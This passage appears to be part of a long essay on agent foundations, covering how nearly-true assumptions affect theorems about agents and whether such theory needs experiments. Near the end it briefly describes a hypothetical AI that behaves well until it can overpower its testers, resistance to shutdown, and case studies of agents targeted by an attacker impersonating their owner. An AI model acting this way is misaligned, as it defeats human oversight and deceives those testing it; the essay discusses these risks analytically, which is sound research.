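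Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that AI systems look human-like only in undemanding tests, and that better tests reveal large differences from people. They cite several studies that found this, and such studies are good evidence about the systems they examined. However, the theorem cannot predict the results of these studies, since its proof would apply in the same way to the labels in ImageNet. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Under that rule, no test result could count against their conclusion.

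The theorem's low standard creates a further difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues. A program passes if it does slightly better than chance at choosing something a person might do. Language models often give replies that a person could have given, and random strings of words almost never qualify, yet van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet the standard. They can reply that the standard concerns ever more complex situations, and no finite set of tests can show what happens in all of them. But then we can't work out from the theorem how complex a situation must be before learning fails, and people may never face situations that complex.

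They could also reply that doing a task well is different from doing it as a person would. An AI system may prove a new theorem by a route no mathematician would take, and a psychologist who used it as a model of mathematical thought would then be misled. This is a reasonable warning for cognitive science, and it doesn't depend on the intractability proof. It also doesn't limit how capable machines can become, because a machine can outperform people without resembling them.

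## What happens to a theorem when its assumptions are only nearly true?

Many of the arguments from learning theory failed because a theorem's assumptions were plainly false in the case at hand. Often, though, the assumptions are nearly true. A surveyor who treats a field as flat knows that Euclid's axioms are false of the Earth's surface. The angles of a triangle on a sphere add up to more than 180 degrees, by an amount proportional to the triangle's area. For a triangular field of one square kilometre, the excess is about a millionth of a degree. The surveyor can rely on Euclid because this second theorem shows how the size of the error depends on how far the assumptions are from true.

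Small violations of the assumptions barely affect the conclusions of some theorems about agents and completely overturn those of others. Anyone who applies a theorem about ideal agents to a real one therefore needs a result or a test that shows how far the agent can depart from the theorem's conclusion. For example, some language models satisfy transitivity in nearly all the triples researchers have sampled, but we can't infer from this figure alone how far their behaviour can stray from expected-utility maximisation.

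### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989) gave a well-known example of a fragile assumption in *The Electronic Mail Game*, which compares common knowledge with something very close to it. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Suppose Ruth and Tom want to meet at the beach if the coast is sunny and at a café if it is raining. The trip to the beach is long, so going there alone is unpleasant. Each of them gets the following payoffs:

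| | Both at the café | Both at the beach | Alone at the café | Alone at the beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (75% of days) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Sun (25% of days) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

If the weather is common knowledge, they can meet in the right place every day and get 1 each time.

Now suppose only Ruth can see the coast. On sunny days her computer automatically sends Tom's a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. The average exchange is 100 messages long. Ruth and Tom can each see how many messages their own computer has sent. Ruth goes to the café when it rains.

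1. If Tom has received nothing, either it is raining (probability 0.75) or it is sunny and the first message got lost (0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025). Rain is 300 times as likely, so he goes to the café.
2. If Ruth sees sun but gets no confirmation, either her message got lost (1%) or Tom's confirmation did (0.99 × 1% = 0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case Tom is at the café. Going to the beach is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 ≈ −0.51, and the café is worth 0. She goes to the café.
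3. If Tom has received one message but no reply to his confirmation, the confirmation is slightly more likely to have got lost than the reply. In that case Ruth goes to the café, by step 2, so he does too.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

They never meet at the beach, even when a hundred messages have got through and both are certain it is sunny. Better equipment doesn't help, because even with a loss rate of one in a million, the last message either of them sent is slightly more likely to have got lost than the reply to it. As the loss rate falls towards zero, their average payoff stays at 0.75, below the 1 that common knowledge permits.

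The result depends on the penalty for a wasted trip and on the confirmations, as well as on the loss rate. Going to the beach is worthwhile for Ruth only if she is more than two thirds sure that Tom will come. If the penalty were 0.5 instead of 2, one third would be enough, and they could meet at the beach whenever her first message arrived. With the penalty at 2, the confirmations prevent them from meeting there, even though they seem to bring the two closer to common knowledge. Without confirmations, Ruth would be 99% sure that Tom had her message, and they could meet on 99% of sunny days.

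Other economists and logicians have varied the set-up. *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. But *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion survives more realistic timing and more than two players. So the size of a departure from common knowledge doesn't determine how much it changes the result, and anyone applying a theorem that assumes common knowledge has to check how information actually travels.

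Two real friends who had seen dozens of confirmations would probably both go to the beach, because few people would follow the argument through a hundred steps. The friends violate a second assumption, unlimited reasoning, and this makes up for violating the first.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem also assumes common knowledge, but an approximate version holds when that assumption is only nearly true. The theorem concerns two agents who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for every possible state of the world, then receive different evidence and update by the rules of probability. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the agents haven't shown each other their evidence.

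For example, suppose Alice and Bob are estimating what fraction of two tossed coins show heads. Alice sees that the first coin is heads and estimates 3/4. Bob sees that the second is tails and estimates 1/4. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob can infer what she saw, so he changes his to 1/2. When he announces his new estimate, Alice infers that his coin is tails and changes hers to 1/2 too.

Real agents have limited time to talk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected this to explain why honest and rational people disagree, but he found that it doesn't. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long it takes two agents to agree to within ε about a quantity between 0 and 1, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, they need at most

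1/(δε²) messages.

With ε and δ both equal to 1/4, the bound of 1/(δε²) is 64 messages. Aaronson thinks the world would be remarkably different if any two people could get that close after an hour's conversation about, say, the chance of a large rise in sea level. The bound doesn't depend on how much each of them knows. If they replace exact estimates with "high", "medium" or "low", the number of messages still grows no faster than 1/(δε²), though with a larger constant.

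The proof uses the average square of the agents' estimates. An estimate based on more information varies more from case to case, so its average square is larger. As long as the probability that the agents disagree by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square can't exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

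Aaronson also showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate this conversation convincingly. The time required doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is about 262,000 when ε and δ are both 1/4. He says the procedure is not practical.

The agents must still be honest and share a prior, and the shared prior is the assumption that economists have criticised most. A nearly shared prior may not be enough. Suppose one doctor puts the chance of a rare disease at one in a thousand and another puts it at one in a million, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both then see a test result that is a thousand times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. The first doctor now thinks the chance is about 50%, and the second thinks it is about 0.1%. Talking won't bring them closer, because they have the same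 evidence. Their odds differed by a factor of about a thousand before the test and still do, so a theorem about nearly shared priors would have to measure how close the priors are by the ratio of their odds, not the difference in probability.

Agents can also agree without being accurate. If Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coin flips, each estimates a probability of 1/2 that the coins match. They agree at once, although they could find the answer by sharing what they saw. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that agreement does bring accuracy under a "substitutes" condition, which roughly requires that one agent's information becomes less useful the more the other already knows. The coins violate this condition because seeing one is useless without seeing the other.

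Agreeing on an action can be harder than agreeing on an estimate. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best. Even when a problem could be solved with little communication, this procedure can take arbitrarily many bits. Aaronson's bound therefore doesn't automatically apply to a team that has to choose what to do.

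### The theory of the second best

The friends in the electronic mail game did better by violating two assumptions than by violating one. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for an optimum cannot be met, the best attainable outcome generally requires departing from the others too.

Suppose a single firm sells paint in a town. Buyers will take Q tonnes at a price of £(100 − Q) per tonne. Each tonne costs £20 to make and does £40 of damage to a river, which nobody pays for. Two conditions for an efficient market fail here, since there is no competition and the price doesn't reflect the damage. The firm makes the most profit by selling 40 tonnes at £60. This happens to be the best amount for the town, because £60 is the full cost of a tonne. The paint is worth £3,200 to its buyers and costs £2,400 in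 production and damage, a net gain of £800. Competition would drive the price down to £20 and sales up to 80 tonnes. The paint would then be worth £4,800 and cost £4,800, so meeting one more condition would reduce the net gain to zero.

The same thing can happen within one agent. A driver expects a 30-minute trip to take 20 minutes, but he always leaves 10 minutes earlier than he thinks he needs to, so he arrives on time. If he stops leaving early but still underestimates the trip, he will be late.

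A proof that a perfectly coherent agent does best doesn't show that an agent with several inconsistencies would gain by removing one of them. Removing one may still help, but that depends on how the remaining inconsistencies interact, which the proof doesn't cover.

### The good regulator theorem

Some theorems assume that an agent performs well but assume nothing about how it reasons. They are attractive for real systems because performance is easier to measure than coherence. The best-known early example comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, as a control tower responds to the positions of aircraft. The state and the response together determine an outcome.

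They counted regulation as successful if it made the outcomes as predictable as possible. Their measure of unpredictability is entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

The proof first shows that all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could use one more often and the other less, in whichever direction made the outcome probabilities more unequal. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not have been optimal. Since the responses all lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a simpler regulator with one fixed response to each state.

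Under the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system. They conclude that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings if it is to regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently, and that the theorem is the foundation of a "theoretical neurology".

The proof supports much less than this. The mapping can give the same response to every state. For example, a device meant to keep a lamp off can cut the power permanently, whatever position the switch is in. This device is a simplest optimal regulator, but nobody could learn anything about the switch from it. The entropy measure also does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so a control tower that made every plane crash would score perfectly. Finally, the theorem covers only exactly optimal regulators and does not deal with learning.

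Conant and Ashby remarked that "model" has so many meanings that almost any claim could seemingly be made true by adjusting the definitions. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that their paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still dispute what it shows. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls the theorem's claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. He offers a different theorem, in which a regulator has to store information before it learns which task it will face. If the possible tasks are varied enough, it has to keep everything relevant about the system.

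*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with apparently no model inside. The paper proves instead that an observer can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. This result covers more cases, but the model may now be part of the observer's description, like the utility function that a user assigned to the thermostat.

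### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A more recent theorem uses many goals to close part of this gap. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that one can work out an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They call an approximation to these probabilities a world model. They don't assume that the agent satisfies Savage's axioms or is built in any particular way.

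The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. Two numbers describe the agent's ability:

- Goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence. "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2.
- Failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent achieves it at least 72% of the time. The same δ has to hold for every goal up to the given depth.

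Suppose a robot stands in front of a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. We want to learn this number from the robot's choices alone. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right first and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so all it can do is pick the more likely option with its first turn.

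| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

As we raise k, the robot switches from right to left at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the number of pushes, 10, gives the correct probability, 0.3. A less capable robot, with a failure rate of 0.5, may pick the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so our estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

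In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Ten pushes need a goal depth of 21, because the robot has to make its first turn, and then each push takes one sub-goal for reaching and pushing the door and another for the result. For p = 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
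|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Unlike others, this theorem already covers imperfect agents. A slightly imperfect agent gives slightly worse estimates, and the formula shows how much worse. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must reflect its environment accurately if it can handle long enough goals.

We can also check the premise without knowing the environment. No agent succeeds more than 100% of the time, so if a robot achieves a goal on 60% of attempts, its failure rate for that goal is at most 0.4. The best option in the door problem always has at least a 50% chance of success, so testing an excellent robot would give a useful bound.

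The theorem handles rare events poorly. If the door jams permanently shut once in a thousand pushes, the robot can't get back to where it was, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Even if a rare event with probability p = 0.001 can be undone, the estimate of p drawn from a perfect agent's choices at a depth of 201 may be off by 0.003, three times the true value. The agent could be very capable, and we still might not be able to tell from its choices that the event ever happens.

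The theorem also doesn't cover agents that look only one step ahead. To open a door on the next step, an agent needs to know which action has the best chance of working, but not what that chance is. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't recover any information about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at one-step goals.

### The experiment and its limits

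A realistic agent may do very well at most goals but fail completely at a few. Its worst failure rate is then 1, which makes the bound's denominator zero and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues therefore tested whether good average performance is enough. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Agents trained on longer records were more capable.

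Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. But a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. A theorem with nearly true assumptions needs this kind of test, though this one covers only one small artificial environment.

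Scaling the test up would be hard. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and estimating each one requires a series of goals. A robot in a house can be in far more states than anyone could list. Researchers would also first have to decide which differences between situations count as different states.

The theorem's other assumptions are also strong. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out fatal accidents. The agent must see the complete state at every step and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. It has unlimited time to reach each sub-goal.

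Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of these assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin for its first turn and then acts optimally has at least half the best possible chance of success at every either-or goal, so its failure rate is at most 1/2, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. Below that limit the procedure works, though its errors are larger. For the door at a depth of 201, a failure rate of 0.1 gives a maximum error of about 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that never randomises.

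Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original proof uses goals like "at most three times in ten pushes", which covers many different sequences of results, and treats each sequence as a separate way to succeed. He instead uses goals with only two alternatives, such as having the door open once or having it stay shut several times in a row. At p = 0.3, the door stays shut three times in a row with probability 0.343 and four times with probability 0.240, so an optimal robot prefers three shuts to a single opening, but a single opening to four shuts. From these two choices we can infer that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

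His second extension, to environments that the agent can only partly observe, holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent in complete darkness can still pass through every state eventually by moving at random, and because it has unlimited time, no other strategy does better at the goals in the proof. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it has to know how likely the door is to open, and if it achieves the goal, it may never find out.

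Cifuentes explains that this works because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in the dark would not need to know the transition probabilities. Adding a penalty for slowness might also make the result false. The extension is valid but hard to apply, because an agent that can't observe the door has no obvious way to become good at predicting it.

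### What "contains a world model" means

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, but it would contain the transition probabilities only in the sense that someone could calculate them from its entries. The theorem still establishes more than Conant and Ashby did, because the recovered numbers have to match the real environment, and a device that always responds in the same way would not satisfy it.

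Other researchers use the term "world model" for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models that predict how an environment changes, models that generate video, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. The theorem does not imply that a capable agent contains a video generator, or any separate component that engineers could find and remove.

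*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training language models to simulate the environments in which AI agents work, and cites the theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. Such training may well be useful, but the theorem is not evidence that it is. If every sufficiently capable agent encodes its environment's transition probabilities, that includes agents never trained to predict anything. Finding out whether explicit training in prediction produces better agents requires experiments that compare agents trained with and without it.

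## Can a theory of agents be built by proof without experiments?

Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about agents and then trained some agents to see how far it held. Many researchers in agent foundations run no experiments. They hope to find the right definitions by thinking, prove theorems about them, and apply the results to AI systems later. Their critics doubt that a theory developed this way will describe any real agent.

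### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to an outlook he thought lay behind this work. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, people who argue about this outlook don't even agree on what they disagree about.

Ngo compared intelligence with two scientific concepts, momentum and fitness. Physicists define momentum as mass times velocity and can prove theorems about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Thick fur, for example, helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, and how much it helps depends on the fox's other traits. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum. Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, because intelligence in people, animals and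 neural networks is messy. He thought that realism also made other ideas seem natural, such as that Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people, or that contradictory preferences are very bad even if they never lead to a loss.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, objected that a simple theory of minds in general could exist even if each mind is messy. Similarly, a fairly simple theory of planets could explain which shapes continents can have, even though no simple equation describes the coastline of Africa.

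Ngo answered that such a theory might be true but of little use, just as mathematical models of evolution don't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy replied that engineers do need theory when they build something from scratch, especially if testing can't reveal a fault. If one car journey in a million ended in an explosion, 10,000 test drives would have a 99% chance of missing the fault. She also noted that people encrypted messages for centuries with almost no theory, but cryptographers can now prove that many systems are secure if a few conjectures are true, for instance that nobody can factor large numbers quickly. These conjectures also have practical support, because people have tried hard to refute them and failed, so cryptography is an example of theory combined with testing.

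Another participant objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. More complicated methods take about n^2.8, and very complicated ones about n^2.4. For n = 1,000, these methods take about 1 billion, 250 million and 16 million steps, ignoring constant factors. Kosoy replied that mathematicians might still find the best possible method, or prove that better methods become more complicated without limit. Either result would be a theory of the subject. But if intelligence is like the second case, we could understand why capable machines are complicated without being able to understand any particular one.

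### Whether the answer matters

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thought that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that this hardly affected the case for studying it. Fitness is central to biology, and biologists have built other theories on it, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so a gene for helping siblings can spread if the siblings gain more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up.

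Rohin Shah doubted that engineers could build much on a concept like that. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can forget how the machine adds numbers, because the result is practically always right. People can stack many layers of such concepts, but errors accumulate if each layer is only roughly right. Demski answered that in computer security, confidence comes from arguments with few assumptions, each very likely, and not from an exact model of the attacker. If each assumption has an independent 99% chance of being true, an argument with five assumptions is 95% likely to hold, while one with fifty is only about 61% likely to.

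Demski and Shah disagreed about what their main disagreement was. Demski thought it was about timing and the alternatives. Neither expected a theory of rationality to arrive in time to affect real AI systems, but Demski was so pessimistic about making AI safe without one that he worked on it anyway. Shah thought they disagreed mainly about whether such a theory would let people build AI systems that they understand better than today's, and also about how bad the prospects were without it. On either account, two people could agree on how mathematical a subject rationality is and still disagree on whether to fund this research.

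After this exchange Ngo split his original claim into two questions. The first is how lawlike the best description of intelligence will turn out to be, and the second is whether intelligence still makes sense at its limit. One animal can be fitter than another, but "a perfectly fit animal" doesn't seem to mean anything, and "a perfectly rational agent" may not either. The second question matters here because many theorems about ideal agents describe that limit. Demski agreed in part, but he pointed out that some of the field's work studies agents with limited computing power. Logical induction, for example, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, which an agent with unlimited computing power would not need to do.

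Ngo later wrote, in a comment on Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025), that his position had changed dramatically and that he now held something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he wasn't sure exactly how close. He added that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. The comment gives no argument for his new view, so it is evidence of little more than how one well-informed person's opinion changed.

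The same disagreement continues in the discussion of *We are confused about agency*. One side holds that anomalies in expected-utility theory point to a better theory, and compares our position to that of physicists before Einstein, who didn't adequately understand space and time. On this view, a theory of agents with limited resources should become the existing theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed. The other side replies that this only describes what such a theory would have to be like if one existed. There might be no single theory, just different models that suit different aspects of limited agents.

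### Altair's case

Altair wants to understand something in the real world, but he spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. He describes his work as neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

Altair argues first that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. An adding machine gets the same sums with gears as with transistors, and we can prove facts about addition without examining either. If agency is like this, we don't need to examine brains or computer chips to understand it. But Altair says he and his colleagues are still working out which abstract structure agency is. Experiments can be useful even for things that don't depend on their material. Sorting is an abstract task, yet programmers time their sorting programs because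 a program's speed depends on the lists people actually give it.

Altair also thinks we lack understanding, not data. Chemists had to collect a lot of data because everyday experience is compatible with many theories of matter. With AI, he says, we already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. We don't yet know what they will produce, for example what fraction of AI systems will show instrumental convergence. He believes his decades of life and his discussions with other researchers have given him enough information about agents.

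One commenter replied that agents may be more like the complex systems that scientists can understand only by observing and simulating them. Even when mathematics does explain such a system, observation may first be needed to show what there is to explain. In the 1930s Max Kleiber found that an animal's energy use rises roughly as the ¾ power of its weight, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Decades later, Geoffrey West and colleagues derived this relationship from a model of the networks that carry resources around the body.

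Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation, which came before electronic computers. Researchers also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. Altair said that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, and doubted that Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper. Two commenters questioned this history. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and that his work on machines came later. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version.

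On either account, theory came before the machines. But Turing started from clerks' calculations, which everyone already recognised as computation, while Altair has no agreed starting point. The precedent shows that this kind of theory is possible for some subjects, but agency may not be one of them.

### The critics

In the longest reply to Altair, a commenter from outside the field says that such precedents are a biased sample. People remember the pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger number that never did. Einstein reportedly said that he would have felt sorry for God if observations had contradicted general relativity, but very few scientists who felt that sure of an elegant theory were right. The commenter thinks computation may have been unusually easy to formalise.

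Someone else replied that most experiments are forgotten too. Thought experiments and mathematics gave us relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and a method that rarely works can still be worthwhile if its successes are this valuable. The critic answered that physicists kept relativity because it passed tests that other theories failed. This answer fits relativity better than Turing machines, since no laboratory test established Turing's definition. But it does raise a serious problem for agent foundations, because checking a proof can catch a mistake in a theorem but not a definition that describes the wrong thing, so a field without tests could keep such a definition for decades.

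The critic also objects that test cases are available now. Humans are fairly general and somewhat agentic, and anyone can easily question a language model. If a theory of agency applies to neither, the critic sees no reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI. People behave like agents with beliefs and goals in some ways but not in others. The critic thinks that finding out which ways may be the most important job of a theory of agency, and that doing so requires data.

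Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, a proposed theory of the basic constituents of matter. The commenter argued that both fields have chosen subjects that shield them from testing, because string theorists study energies that physicists can't reach and agent foundations researchers study ideal superintelligences that nobody can build. Altair replied that the commenter had misunderstood his work, because he wants a theory of agency in general that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter answered that they had meant ideal superintelligence as a description of the field's method, not its goal, and asked to see the predictions.

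The comparison with string theory is unfair in one respect, because theories of agents are easier to test. A direct test of string theory might need about a million billion times the energy of collisions in the largest particle accelerator, whereas a test on a language model may cost a few pence. One participant in the discussion had predicted that language models would be fairly good at predicting data from Solomonoff's prior without special training, and he reported that they apparently were. Together with the experiments on transformers and universal prediction, this is some evidence that a theory of ideal learners can suggest facts about real ones. He himself called the connection very loose, and it concerns prediction, not action. But if tests are this cheap, the lack of them is also harder to excuse than in string theory.

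Altair clarified that by "experiments" he meant things like training a neural network, not all contact with reality. He sees no use for such experiments at his present stage. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality well enough, and he intends to work out concrete applications once he has a theory with strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one yet, and he expected it might take a few more. He said the whole purpose of his research is to eventually apply it to reduce the risk from AI.

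This makes his position much more reasonable than the essay suggests. Nobody can test a theory that doesn't exist yet. But worrying about assumptions is a weaker check than it sounds, because the same person chooses and judges them. Savage didn't notice that his own choices broke his axioms until he considered Allais's example.

### Three uses of a formal model

Part of the dispute arises because a formal model can serve three purposes, each of which needs different evidence. Biologists have used the theory of fitness for all three.

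| Use | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying a concept | Fitness is about expected descendants, not strength or long life | The definition fits clear cases and resolves confusions |
| Giving a possible mechanism | Animals could evolve to help their relatives through kin selection | A proof or simulation shows that the mechanism can work; to claim that it operates in a real system, someone has to find it there |
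| Predicting behaviour | Ground squirrels with close relatives nearby will give more alarm calls | Measurements of the system, and new observations that match the prediction |

Much of agent foundations aims to clarify concepts. *Deconfusion* calls this one of the field's main goals and explains that researchers have strong intuitions that certain things should be definable but haven't managed to define them. Thought experiments and proofs suit this work. For example, a researcher doesn't need an experiment to reject a definition of "agent" that includes every rock.

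Even here, experiments may eventually be necessary. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair asks how we could tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an agent. A definition that answers this has to give sensible results on real networks. The biologist Michael Levin thinks philosophical debates about which systems are agents are mostly futile, as *Properties of current AIs and some predictions* reports. He thinks we should find out by experiment which kind of model lets us predict and control a system most efficiently, and treat the system as having the corresponding degree of agency. On this view, a thermostat has little agency because we can predict and control it using only its wiring diagram. But his test depends on what the experimenter wants to predict and which models she has thought of, so theorists still have to supply the models.

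One consistent example can refute a claim that something must or cannot happen. Thornley's rule for agents with preferential gaps is such an example, and it shows without any experiment that these agents can avoid dominated strategies. It doesn't show that any trained system follows the rule. Ngo treats these as separate tasks in his current plan. He wants to develop a mathematical theory that describes an intelligent agent as a group of interacting subagents, and then search the weights and activations of neural networks for the patterns of interaction it predicts. One reader expects current networks to be too messy to contain such a structure. The search could show who is right, provided that the theory includes a criterion for failure before the search begins.

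Prediction is the most demanding use. To predict how often a particular AI system will resist shutdown, a researcher needs facts about its training and situation, as well as tests on cases she did not use to build her predictive model. Altair's question about what fraction of systems will undergo instrumental convergence also calls for a prediction. A researcher can't answer it with the power-seeking theorems, because they are based on counts of possible reward functions, not real systems.

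### Powerful agents in late 2026

Altair wrote in 2025 that he could not experiment on powerful agents because none existed, and that building one to study would be too dangerous. He added that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. That last claim has become harder to defend. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) observe that developers increasingly rely on AI systems' capacity for some agency, by which they mean the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents.

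Researchers already study this capacity directly. Bau Lab (2026) published 16 case studies of autonomous AI agents. In one, an attacker pretended to be the owner of two agents, Doug and Mira, and claimed that someone had compromised his credentials. Both agents refused to believe him, although their way of checking was circular. In another, Doug noticed a recurring form of manipulation and warned Mira without being told to, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. Some of the attacks went differently than the researchers had expected, so they learned things they had not worked out beforehand. A theorist can use these cases to find behaviour that needs explaining, though not to estimate how common it is.

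Other tests address questions the theory has raised. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes one in his newsletter. An agent gets a sample of unknown material, a simulator of how heat flows through it and the results of one heating experiment. It may design four more experiments, then must report the material's properties and predict a further measurement. The simulator may be wrong in a way the agent isn't told about, for example because the real sample contains a glued joint. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning settings.

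Researchers in embedded agency study how an agent should reason when the truth isn't among its hypotheses. This experiment measures how well some agents cope with a version of that problem, but it doesn't show what method they use. A theory of limited agents might explain why more reasoning helped and predict in which new cases it will help.

Some critics think that current models have already refuted older work in the field. One of them attributes three assumptions to it:

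- An AI system's decision process is separate from its model of the world.
- The decision process is short enough for people to understand.
- As systems become more capable, it approaches an ideal decision theory.

The critic says none of these assumptions hold for language models, which mix everything together in one network. These models are good evidence that a capable system doesn't need a separate module for decisions, but weaker evidence against the other two assumptions, because researchers understand the networks too poorly to rule out a simple process somewhere inside them.

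Defenders of Altair's approach can reply that none of these systems is powerful in the relevant sense, because the people who tested them could switch them off. A system able to overpower its testers might behave well until it had the chance, and nobody could safely repeat that experiment after a bad result. So researchers have to extrapolate to some extent, and they need a theory to work out which properties will persist as systems grow more capable. One supporter of theory-first research expects the correct theory to fit current models partially and stronger ones better. Researchers can test that expectation today on a series of increasingly capable models, and a worsening fit along the series would be evidence against the theory.

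Altair cannot dismiss such tests by arguing that existing agents are too different from powerful ones. He says he has learned enough from decades of observing agents, and those were existing agents too. If existing agents are similar enough to powerful AI systems to guide his choice of axioms, they can also provide evidence against those axioms.
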